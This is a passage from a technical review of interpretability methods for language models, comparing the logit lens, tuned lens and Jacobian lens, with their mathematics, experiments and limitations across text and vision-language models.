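In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) compared two decoders on GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They connected it to a vision encoder by training a 50-million-parameter adapter, leaving both models unchanged. On pictures of dogs on grass, they compared the scores for "dog" and "grass" at every patch. With the logit lens, "grass" scored higher almost everywhere in the early layers, and "dog" began to score higher on the dog patches only in the middle layers. With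 a Jacobian lens, which corrects for the average effect of the remaining layers, "dog" scored higher on those patches by layer 12, while "grass" still scored higher on the grass patches.

A decoder can rank the correct word above an incorrect one simply because it favours that word regardless of the input. Lee and colleagues controlled for this bias with six pictures of dogs and six of cats. They counted how often "dog" ranked above "cat" on the dog pictures and subtracted how often it did so on the cat pictures. The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50 of 78. Until about layer 45, the logit lens ranked "dog" higher even on the cat pictures, so much of its output at those depths reflected a bias towards one word and had little to do with the picture.

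They also trained a linear classifier on the adapter's output. It separated object patches from background with an AUC of 0.96, meaning it would score a random object patch above a random background patch 96 per cent of the time. The language model's layers together added at most 0.03. Finding the object is easier than naming it, so this result alone doesn't show that "dog" was present from the start. But combined with the dog-and-cat comparison, it is strong evidence that the adapter had already supplied much of the information that the language model seemed to compute when viewed through the logit lens.

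The adapter's output did not resemble word embeddings. The cosine similarity between an image token and its closest word embedding averaged 0.059, against 0.057 for random vectors of the same length. The cosine similarity between the average image state and the average text state rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer. The logit lens therefore became reliable as image states moved into the coordinates of text, and the model may have recognised the object at a different layer.

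Lee and colleagues then added the Jacobian direction for "cat" to the states at the dog's positions, scaled to one fifth of their length. The logit for "cat" overtook "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials, and the model's answers changed to "cat", though it usually still reported the dog's colour correctly. Adding the *unembedding* direction for "cat" at the same strength changed the outcome in at most one of the 24 trials. The unembedding direction evidently did not represent "cat" to the later layers at that depth, which is more direct evidence of basis mismatch than any readout.

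The result did not extend to three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In these models, the Jacobian lens found no comparable early signal, and the logit lens did better in the late layers. The same intervention changed at most one answer in twelve, although the models answered correctly without it. The reason is unclear because these models differ from GLM-5.2 in family and training as well as size. They may form the concept later, or they may represent it in a form that neither lens can decode.

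Late layers can also be hard to read, for a different reason. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applies the logit lens to image positions at layers 26 to 28 of a vision-language model and gets mostly commas, articles and prepositions. Once a direction common to text in general is removed, the same positions decode to words like "bench" and "refrigerator". This direction had masked the content much as a constant offset would, so a rotation would not have helped.

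The broadest comparison, *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), covers fifteen vision-language models. It decodes each image state by finding the words with the most similar stored states, rather than by applying the output matrix. The stored states were taken from several layers as models processed words in about three million image captions. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the top five words related to the patch or the rest of the picture. It found a match for 68 per cent of image positions with this method, 32 per cent when comparing with the model's input embeddings, and 24 per cent with the logit lens.

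Captions are full of words for visible things, so some matches could arise by chance. But when Krojer and colleagues tracked one model during training, the share rose from about 12 per cent after 100 steps to about 71 per cent at the end, which chance can't explain. The score measures whether a description suits the picture, so it tests plausibility and, indirectly, presence. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the model's later behaviour depends on what these descriptions name.

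The tuned lens, which learns a map from each layer to the output, did not solve this problem. Krojer and colleagues tried it on four models. It scored slightly higher than the logit lens on one, at 8.9 per cent against 7.1, and lower on the other three. One likely reason is that these models were trained to predict captions, so training did not require their outputs at image positions to describe the image. Even a map that reproduces those outputs perfectly may therefore reveal little about the image patch.

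In the stored states, layer number also did not reliably indicate which coordinates a state used. Image states at the input were often most similar to text states from around layers 8 to 16, so two positions in the same layer can need different decoders if one holds text and the other holds part of an image.

Even this method needed correcting on two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where it originally found only about a third of image positions interpretable. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to a few stored states that were the closest match for most image positions, whatever the picture showed. Standardising each coordinate, which Timkey and van Schijndel had recommended for rogue dimensions, removed these false matches. With the same models and images, the interpretable share rose to roughly 50 to 80 per cent at every layer.

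## The tuned lens: a trained map from each layer to the output

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct the logit lens for the later layers' average contribution and for the change of coordinates between layers. Each layer's translator applies a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a vector $b_\ell$ before the model's own output step:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

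The matrix and the vector stay the same for every prompt.

### Fitting the translators

Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only the translators. The aim is to bring each layer's readout $q_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final output $p$, averaged over many texts $x$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_\ell(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a middle-layer state indicates only that the answer will be a colour, and the model's final answer is "red" on 60 per cent of such prompts and "blue" on the rest. The readout with the lowest expected divergence assigns 60 per cent to "red" and 40 per cent to "blue", so it ranks "red" first whether or not the model has computed a colour yet.

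Every translator starts as the identity matrix with a zero vector, so training begins from the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. A full set of translators took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. Reusing the unembedding helps limit the compute needed. For the largest GPT-2, a translator's matrix has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding for each layer would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings needed more training and often still predicted worse.

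The recipe seems fairly robust on text. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained its own lenses for Pythia with a different optimiser, and their layer-by-layer scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with those of the public lens. But a lens that starts as the logit lens doesn't always improve on it. Krojer and colleagues also initialised their translators to the identity, and used weight decay to pull them back towards it. At image positions in one vision-language model, the early readouts became more interpretable, but the interpretable share fell by 31 to 44 percentage points at layers 24 to 31.

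### Why train on the model's own output?

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. Belrose and colleagues chose this target to remove the incentive to learn anything beyond what the model has learned. A decoder trained on correct answers can instead learn to solve the task itself. If a model wrongly answers "blue" when asked for the colour of the fourth planet, training would reward such a decoder for working out "red", but would reward the tuned lens for predicting "blue".

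The argument has a gap, because the training target is the output of *all* the layers. A translator at layer 20 of a 60-layer model can lower its loss by predicting what the next forty layers will compute. Training on the model's output doesn't reward the lens for learning facts the model lacks, but it can reward it for outputting conclusions that the model only computes in later layers.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training directly. The researchers prompted six open models with 20,000-token sequences of letters such as "F Q V F". Each sequence was generated by a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a letter at each step. Because the researchers had defined all 40 processes, they knew the true probability of every next letter.

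At most layers, lenses trained on those true probabilities came closer to them than the model's own output did. Lenses trained on shuffled or random targets did much worse, so the states did contain the relevant information. The worry about correct labels was therefore justified. Balcells and colleagues accept that a lens trained on the true probabilities may rely on mechanisms the model doesn't use.

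More surprisingly, the standard tuned lens's readouts in the early to middle layers were also closer to the true probabilities than the final output was, even though the lens wasn't trained on those probabilities. Balcells and colleagues reason that the lens can't have learned them from its training target, so the model must form a nearly optimal prediction that later layers make slightly worse, perhaps by applying expectations from ordinary text.

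That may be right, but averaging could produce the same result. Suppose the true probability of "F" is 70 per cent, and the model gives 60 per cent on half the prompts and 80 per cent on the other half, for reasons the lens can't detect. The lens minimises its loss by outputting 70 per cent every time, which matches the true probability. So even a lens trained only on the model's output can produce a prediction the model never made.

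Balcells and colleagues have better evidence that the models use the information itself, which the lens could not have shown. When they intervened by replacing the part of the state that encodes the process's likely hidden state, the output shifted towards what the replacement implied.

### Better predictions and shared directions

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters, including the Pythia, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM families. One of their measures was perplexity, which is lower when a readout gives more probability to the token that comes next. A perplexity of 10 is as bad as guessing among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned lens consistently had much lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its results varied less between separately trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced sensible words in the layers before layer 21, where even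 the repaired logit lens had failed.

The lens was also far less biased towards particular tokens. The loss helps to explain this. If training could add a separate constant to every token's logit, the loss would be lowest when each token's average probability in the readouts equalled its average in the final output. The vector $b_\ell$ has fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so training can only approximate this match.

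More sensible words are weak evidence of better decoding. In one check, the tuned lens paper decoded weight matrices from a small Pythia model and scored how closely related the top tokens were in meaning. For one set of attention weights, the logit lens scored 0.075 on the real weights and 0.070 on randomly shuffled ones, while the tuned lens scored 0.124 and 0.116. The tuned lens therefore scored higher on shuffled weights than the logit lens did on real ones.

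Belrose and colleagues therefore also ran causal tests. They reasoned that if the lens relies on a direction in the state, removing that direction should affect the model too. Their method for finding such directions, causal basis extraction, scores a direction $v$ by how much a function $f$ changes when $v$ is erased:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big].$$

Here $r(h,v)$ is the state after erasure, which replaces the state's component along $v$ with that component's average over many texts. Setting the component to zero could create a state unlike any that normally occurs in the model, and the damage might then be poor evidence of what the direction encodes. With the tuned lens as $f$, the method searches for the most influential direction, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.

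Belrose and colleagues then erased the same directions in the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the Spearman correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. They found no directions that had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens overall, and erasing even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

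This is good evidence that the lens was not using information irrelevant to the model. But the correlation may partly reflect how much states vary along each direction, because replacing a component with its average changes little if the component was always near that average.

A direction could still affect the lens and the model in different ways, so Belrose and colleagues also measured *stimulus-response alignment*. They took the ten directions with the most influence on the lens and replaced the state's components along them with those from a randomly chosen text. This changes the readout (the stimulus) and, after the remaining layers have run, the model's output (the response). If "dog" becomes more likely in the readout and "cat" less likely, the same should happen in the output. The score compares the two sets of changes in log probability, giving more weight to tokens that had a high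 probability in the model's output. It is 1 when the changes match in direction and proportion, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

In Pythia 160M, alignment generally rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. The rise is expected because fewer layers remain to alter the effect. The rise also means that the evidence is weakest in the earlier layers, where the logit lens most needs replacing.

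### How a lens can pass both tests and name the wrong step

Neither test checks whether the lens's output reflects what the model has computed by that layer. Suppose the state at layer 20 represents Mars but not yet red. In the training texts, states like this usually led to "red", so the translator maps the Mars direction to the output direction for "red".

Erasing Mars now makes "red" less likely in the readout. It also makes "red" less likely in the output, because later layers would have derived the colour from the planet. The lens therefore scores well on both influence and alignment, even though its readout shows a colour the model hasn't yet computed. A lens that correctly showed "Mars" would score worse on alignment, because erasing Mars would lower "Mars" in the readout but "red" in the output. The test favours lenses that show the answer before the model has computed it, which the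 tuned lens tends to do on questions with a known hidden step.

Barez and colleagues therefore describe the tuned lens as designed mainly to show what a model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing. The difference can matter in practice. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested whether lenses could identify the best layer for steering, which means adding a concept's vector to the state to change the output. The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B at each of its 26 layers to find where steering worked best, then checked whether each lens gave its highest score at the same layer.

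The tuned lens picked the best layer for steering only on geography questions, and the plain logit lens worked better overall. The paper attributes this to steering adding a vector that the unembedding decodes directly, without a learned correction. This explanation is incomplete because the later layers also process the added vector, but the result shows that a trained correction can make a lens less useful for choosing where to intervene.

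### A gain that ignores the prompt

In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens had little to do with decoding. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the direction that each lens associates with each token. The average cosine similarity was about 0.9, so the learned matrix had barely changed the directions. Yet the two lenses almost never agreed on the top word.

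The tuned lens's better predictions in these layers came from its constant vector, which is the same on every prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed this vector, the KL divergence between the tuned lens's and logit lens's readouts fell almost to zero. The matrix was effectively the identity. A tuned readout can still vary with the prompt because it also includes the state, but the tuned lens decodes that state as the logit lens does, and the logit lens's readouts at these depths were mostly noise.

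The usual training recipe may contribute to this result, since it starts the matrix at the identity and may push it only weakly away from there. The finding doesn't extend to later layers, where the matrix may have a larger effect. Still, it shows how a lens can predict better without decoding more from the state.

For example, suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 60 per cent on every prompt. The other 40 per cent goes to "red" on half the prompts and to "blue" on the other half. The table compares two readouts on a prompt from the "red" half, assuming that the actual next words follow the model's probabilities. On a prompt from the "blue" half, the second readout's figures for "red" and "blue" are swapped.

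| | "the" | "red" | "blue" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's final output | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Readout that is the same on every prompt | 60% | 20% | 20% | 2.6 |
| Readout that identifies the colour but underrates "the" | 5% | 90% | 5% | 6.3 |

The constant readout has much lower perplexity, although it reveals nothing about the prompt. The other readout identifies the colour every time but scores badly because it gives a common word too little probability. Perplexity combines these two kinds of error, so a lens can reach lower perplexity without becoming more faithful. To check for this, one could remove the constant vector or compare the lens with a readout that always returns the model's average output.

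### Moving the lens to a fine-tuned model

Belrose and colleagues tested whether a lens trained on one model also works on a fine-tuned version of it, which would avoid training a new lens for every version. They trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied its translators, with Vicuna's own unembedding, to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They compared this with a lens trained on Vicuna.

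On conversations from an Anthropic dataset, the two lenses matched Vicuna's output about equally well. On general text, the transferred lens's KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. English tokens average roughly four bytes, so the largest gap is more than one bit per token, which isn't negligible. The transferred lens still did much better than the logit lens.

Belrose and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning barely affects the representations the lens uses, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the same decoder on a model before and after fine-tuning. But the comparison averages over ordinary text, so a change that matters only on rare prompts would hardly affect the result. Good transfer of the lens to a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has added no hidden behaviour.

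### What the trajectories retain

Another program can also use a prediction trajectory as data, for example to detect prompt injections (text meant to hijack a model's instructions). In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much information from the hidden states survives in the trajectory. They asked three vision-language models for a one-word answer to whether a picture of three to ten simple objects contained a particular one, such as a blue sphere. They then trained simple classifiers to recover other facts about the picture from the hidden states, from the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, or from the model's final scores. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

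| What the classifier received | Object's colour (chance 12%) | Object's shape (chance 33%) | Average error in counting other objects (baseline 2.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 85% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for two words at every layer | 62% | 93% | 1.13 |
| Final scores for the same two words | 14% | 37% | 1.78 |
| As many final scores as the trajectory has numbers | 85% | 98% | 1.27 |

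A trajectory for two words, "yes" and "no", retained much of the information about the object and some about the rest of the scene. Someone looking at the readouts would see only these words becoming more or less likely, but the exact scores also carried information about colour and shape. Most of this information was also available in the model's final scores, as the last row shows. An equally long list of final scores contained more information about the object's colour and shape, but slightly less about the number of other objects.

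These results show what information the scores contain, but not whether the model uses it. They suggest that a monitoring program could use the scores to detect things that a person reading the decoded words would miss.

### Linear shortcuts and later words

At about the same time as the tuned lens, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a similar method with a different training target. They used linear regression to predict the state at any later layer $m$ from the state at layer $\ell$:

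$$\min_A\ \sum_s \big\|A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_m^{(s)}\big\|^2,$$

where $s$ runs over example sentences. With the last layer as $m$, the model's output step turns the predicted state into a readout. Regression tries to match every coordinate of the later state, including those with little effect on the next word. It also needs much less computing power than training on KL divergence. But the final state contains the model's answer, so this method too can learn to anticipate it.

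Yom Din and colleagues fitted the maps on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. In GPT-2's early layers, the top word decoded through these maps matched the model's final choice 28 to 45 per cent of the time. Up to layer 44 of 48, the maps were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than decoding the unchanged state. Applying maps fitted on Wikipedia to news text, or the reverse, reduced their accuracy on GPT-2 by 5.5 to 8 per cent on average. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) compressed the maps by passing each state through a bottleneck 1 per cent as wide as the original.

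All the lenses omit the information that later attention blocks would bring in from other positions. To measure how much this matters, Yom Din and colleagues replaced those blocks in a 24-layer GPT-2 with linear maps that could not move information between positions. This did less harm than replacing the feedforward or normalisation steps. They suggest that on most text the model has gathered the context it needs by the early layers, and that later attention matters only in more delicate cases. These may well include questions that need several steps of reasoning.

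The other related method comes from *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a single state in GPT-J-6B contains information about words beyond the next one. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York", so the test is whether "York" can already be predicted from the state at "in".

Linear maps recovered some of this information, but it worked much better to insert the state into a separate run of the model, after a prompt of vectors trained to draw out the later words. This method predicted the word after next with more than 48 per cent accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline that used only the preceding word. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers for the word after next and at the last layer for the immediate next word.

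These figures come from one model and only from places where it had predicted the next word correctly. The decoder also received the correct next word, "New", and could use all of GPT-J's remaining layers. The state may therefore have supplied only part of the information needed to predict "York", with those layers computing the rest. Even so, the gap over the baseline shows that middle-layer states carry information about words further ahead. Training does little to make the tuned lens display this information, because the target at each position is only the next word.

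## The Jacobian lens: decoding by average effect on later output

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from an intermediate state, so it can show an answer that the model has not yet computed. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which has no prediction target. Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a tiny change to a middle-layer state would change the model's final-layer states, average the result over many texts, and use the averaged matrix as the decoder. The top words are those that the state generally makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

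### From one prompt to an average

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes very slightly. If a function takes in several numbers and returns several, every output has a derivative with respect to every input, and the Jacobian is the matrix that holds them all. For example, the function $f(a,b) = (a+b,\ ab)$ has the Jacobian

$$J_f(a,b) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}.$$

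At (1, 7), raising $a$ by 0.01 raises the two outputs by 0.01 and 0.07. At (1, 0), the same change doesn't affect the second output. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes around one input, and it can be quite different around another.

For the lens, the input is the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the final state at position $t'$. Attention carries information forward, so a change at one position can alter the final state there and at every later position. Each such pair of positions has its own Jacobian, which also depends on the rest of the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average over all these pairs and over 1,000 passages resembling the text used in a model's initial training:

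$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The Jacobian lens averages over prompts because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a concept with how that prompt uses the concept. Suppose we slightly strengthen "Mars" in the state on three prompts. The invented numbers below show how fast three logits rise.

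| Prompt | "Mars" | "red" | "two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the planets | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The colour of the fourth planet | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| How many moons the fourth planet has | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

"Mars" has the largest average effect, although it has the largest effect on only one of the prompts. Each prompt uses the planet differently, so averaging dilutes the effects on "red" and "two". But if most of the prompts had asked about colours, "red" would have had the largest average effect. The lens therefore depends on fitting texts that use each concept in varied ways, as ordinary prose probably does for common concepts.

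### Computing the matrix

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, works backwards from one number at a time, so the algorithm builds each layer's matrix row by row. It first runs the model on a passage and stores the state at every layer and position. It then sums the first coordinate of the final state across all positions and backpropagates from that sum to get its derivative with respect to every stored state. Averaging these derivatives over positions gives the first row of every layer's matrix. The other coordinates give the other rows in the same way, and the algorithm then averages the matrices over passages. Summing over the later positions instead of averaging changes only the matrix's scale, which normalisation removes.

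Each passage therefore needs one forward pass and $d$ backward passes. With 5,000 coordinates and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, that makes five million backward passes. This computation happens only once, and each readout afterwards needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

Far fewer than 1,000 passages may be enough. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on ten passages recovered known intermediates better than the logit and tuned lenses did, and more passages brought only modest gains. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, reports fitting a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour, using four passages and eight H200 GPUs. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used the full 1,000 passages and needed about three hours to fit a lens for Qwen3.6-27B on at most three B200 GPUs.

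Gurnee and colleagues measure effects on the second-to-last layer by default, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. They also tried holding the attention patterns fixed and taking medians instead of means, but these changes made little difference to recovery. Nanda points out that variants of the lens that counted only effects at the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage came from counting effects on later positions.

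Models can recall a fact before they use it. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", although the next word is unlikely to be "basketball". That information may affect the output several tokens later, and only a lens that measures later effects can capture this.

### Decoding with the matrix

The readout multiplies the state by the averaged Jacobian before the usual output step:

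$$\text{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix leaves $h_\ell$ unchanged and gives back the logit lens. The residual stream shows what this omits. At a single position, the final state is $h_\ell$ plus the later updates $u_k$, so its Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

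The logit lens keeps the identity term and drops the sum, which describes how the later layers' outputs change when the state changes. Few layers remain near the output, so the two lenses agree closely there. The Jacobian for a later position has no identity term, because the state can affect later positions only through attention.

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes the effect of small changes in the state, but the formula applies it to the whole state, which is not small. A proper linear approximation around the average state $\bar h$ would be $f(\bar h) + J_\ell(h_\ell - \bar h)$. The lens omits the constant part of this expression, so it cannot improve its predictions with a learned constant as the tuned lens does. But every state contains something like the average state, so $J_\ell\bar h$ can rank the same words higher on every prompt.

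Each token also has its own direction in the lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that the logit for token $w$ is proportional to the inner product of the state with the vector

$$d_w = J_\ell^\top\,\Gamma\,u_w,$$

where $u_w$ is the token's unembedding vector and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of the final normalisation's learned scales. The remaining factor depends on the size of the transformed state and is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on the inner products. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds that, because averaging is linear, a token's averaged direction is also the one along which a small step raises its average score fastest. Researchers can therefore use the same vectors to read a concept and to add or remove it.

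*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" among its top words at layer 21 and first at layers 22 to 24, then gives words such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The two lenses therefore give different readouts of the same states, but one example cannot show that the model needed the word, because spiders are so closely associated with webs.

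### Why use derivatives instead of regression?

The tuned lens and the linear shortcuts of Yom Din and colleagues also use one matrix per layer. They differ from the Jacobian lens mainly in how they choose that matrix, and a small example shows why this matters.

Let $x$ be 1 if the model has identified the planet as Mars and 0 if it hasn't. Later layers turn $x$ into two logits. The logit for "red" jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 0.5$, because the model takes the further step of recalling the colour only once the planet is clear enough. The logit for "Mars" is $0.2x$.

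| Method | Weight on "red" | Weight on "Mars" | Top word when $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression through the two data points | 1 | 0.2 | "red" |
| Average derivative at the two data points | 0 | 0.2 | "Mars" |

Regression compares states that contain Mars with states that don't, so it picks up everything the later layers do with Mars. The derivatives are taken on the flat parts of the step, where a slight change in $x$ does not affect "red". Nanda explains more generally that an infinitesimal change leaves the network's nonlinearities in the same state, so it does not trigger the further processing that a regression would include.

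The Jacobian lens is causal in the sense that it measures how the output responds to changes in the model's state, but it considers only very small changes, so it can miss the effect of removing a concept entirely. Removing Mars from this model's state would lower the logit for "red" by 1 and the logit for "Mars" by only 0.2, yet the derivatives completely miss the effect on "red". If a concept influenced the output *only* through such jumps, the lens would show no effect, however much the model relied on that concept.

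The example also depends on $x$ being either 0 or 1. Suppose instead that $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the jump is smooth but very steep. A few states fall on the steep part, where the derivatives are very large. They raise the average derivative for "red" to about 0.8, which equals the regression slope, and both methods rank "red" first.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, derive the general rule. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then under mild conditions

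$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

and the right-hand side is the slope of the best linear regression. They therefore treat the Jacobian lens as an approximation to that regression, with one error because real states are not Gaussian and another because no linear map can reproduce a curved function. In Qwen3-8B both errors shrank towards the output, which they offer as an explanation for the lens's failure in early layers.

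The Mars example suggests a less favorable view of regression as a target, since the Jacobian lens recovers the intermediate there only because the states are not Gaussian. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) also object that transformer states are known to be far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few very large coordinates.

The template lens, a second method from Gurnee and colleagues, provides some evidence on this point. It finds a direction for each word by averaging the states just before that word appears, and they justify it partly with the same Gaussian identity. If real states were close to Gaussian, it should behave much like the Jacobian lens. In practice, it sometimes jumps to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. We would expect this if the gap between derivatives and regression matters in real models, though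 the template and Jacobian lenses also differ in other ways.

### What survives the averaging

Ostrow and colleagues take a different approach and ask which directions in the state have a large effect after averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they split the size of the averaged response into three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the response to a small change along $v$. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is high if the change affects successive later positions in the same way, and context coherence, $\rho_c$, is high if it has the same effect in different texts. A direction that pushes the output one way in half of all texts and the opposite way in the rest has a context coherence of zero, so it disappears from the matrix however strong its effect is in each text.

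In four open models, the lens's leading directions scored higher than random ones on these measures. Ostrow and colleagues also trained small transformers on sequences governed by three hidden variables. When they made the variables differ in persistence or consistency, the lens generally ranked them in the order the theory predicted, though the results for context coherence were noisier. The tests on language models used one dataset and one layer per model, so they provide little evidence about how the factors change with depth.

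The theory explains why averaging favours "Mars" over "red" in the earlier table, since the tendency to say a concept's name is fairly consistent across texts. It also implies that if a model uses a concept in an unusual way in one rare kind of prompt, that use will barely affect the matrix, so the lens may miss it even when it determines the model's answer on those prompts.

Yan and colleagues examined which positions contribute to the average. They measured how strongly each pair of positions was connected by the squared size of its Jacobian, and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of the strong pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour. Others involved a few positions that influenced, or drew on, much of the text.

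Keeping only the strongest 20 per cent of pairs improved the lens on Qwen3-8B. The number of layer-and-position cells with a known intermediate among the top ten words rose from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt, averaged over six tasks. The gain varied by task, and the number fell slightly on multi-step factual questions. Keeping only the strongest 1 per cent made the lens worse than the original. Averaging over all pairs evidently adds noise, but the weaker pairs also carry some information.

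Another possible remedy is to average separately over different kinds of state. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight averages using positive or negative weights. The decoder is still a single matrix per layer, so it cannot adapt to an individual prompt.

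### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than a state has coordinates, so unrestricted combinations of the lens's token directions can usually reproduce any state exactly. Saying that a state "contains" certain words would then be meaningless. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time and only positive amounts of each. The J-space is the set of vectors that these combinations can form, usually from at most 25 directions.

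They set the limit for each state by adding token directions one at a time until the next improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The typical count levelled off at around 25 in the middle layers. The lens directions then explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in the states beyond what random directions explained.

This figure means that a list of top words leaves most of the variation in a state undescribed. *J-Space* points out that it does not mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions, and that variance does not translate directly into an amount of information. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by the averaging can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. The J-space could therefore have a large effect on behaviour despite its small share of the variance, but only interventions can establish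 whether it does.

The J-space also seems to hold few unrelated concepts at once. Sonnet 4.5 was given a long list of unrelated words to read. At any given comma, only about six of the words read so far ranked in the top 25 in at least one middle-band layer, and only one or two did in any single layer. With lists of related words, such as animals, many appeared together, including some the model hadn't read yet. A word can therefore appear in the readout because of its category, and the model may still be able to retrieve a word that doesn't appear.

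### The layers where readouts make sense

In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise for about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues find the lens useful between roughly 38 and 92 per cent of the network's depth. In these layers, readouts concentrate on a few words, and the top word tends to persist across neighbouring positions, as we would expect if it reflected a topic or task. In later layers, the lens mostly shows the next token.

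These boundaries come from the lens's own readouts, so they could reflect its limitations. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test without the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the state also changed gradually. From about 38 per cent of depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

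This suggests that something in the model itself changes around that depth, but earlier states may still contain readable concepts. For instance, the R-lens recovered "Italy" from early layers where the ordinary Jacobian lens could not.

Other researchers have had to choose a layer for models whose band has been mapped less thoroughly. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses a readout layer two thirds of the way through every model, chosen before the results were known. This avoids picking whichever layer gives the best results, though the most informative layer may differ between models and tasks.

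### What cannot appear in a readout

Each direction belongs to one token, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. The template lens can decode longer words such as "photosynthesis", but someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance, and it brings back the tendency to skip ahead.

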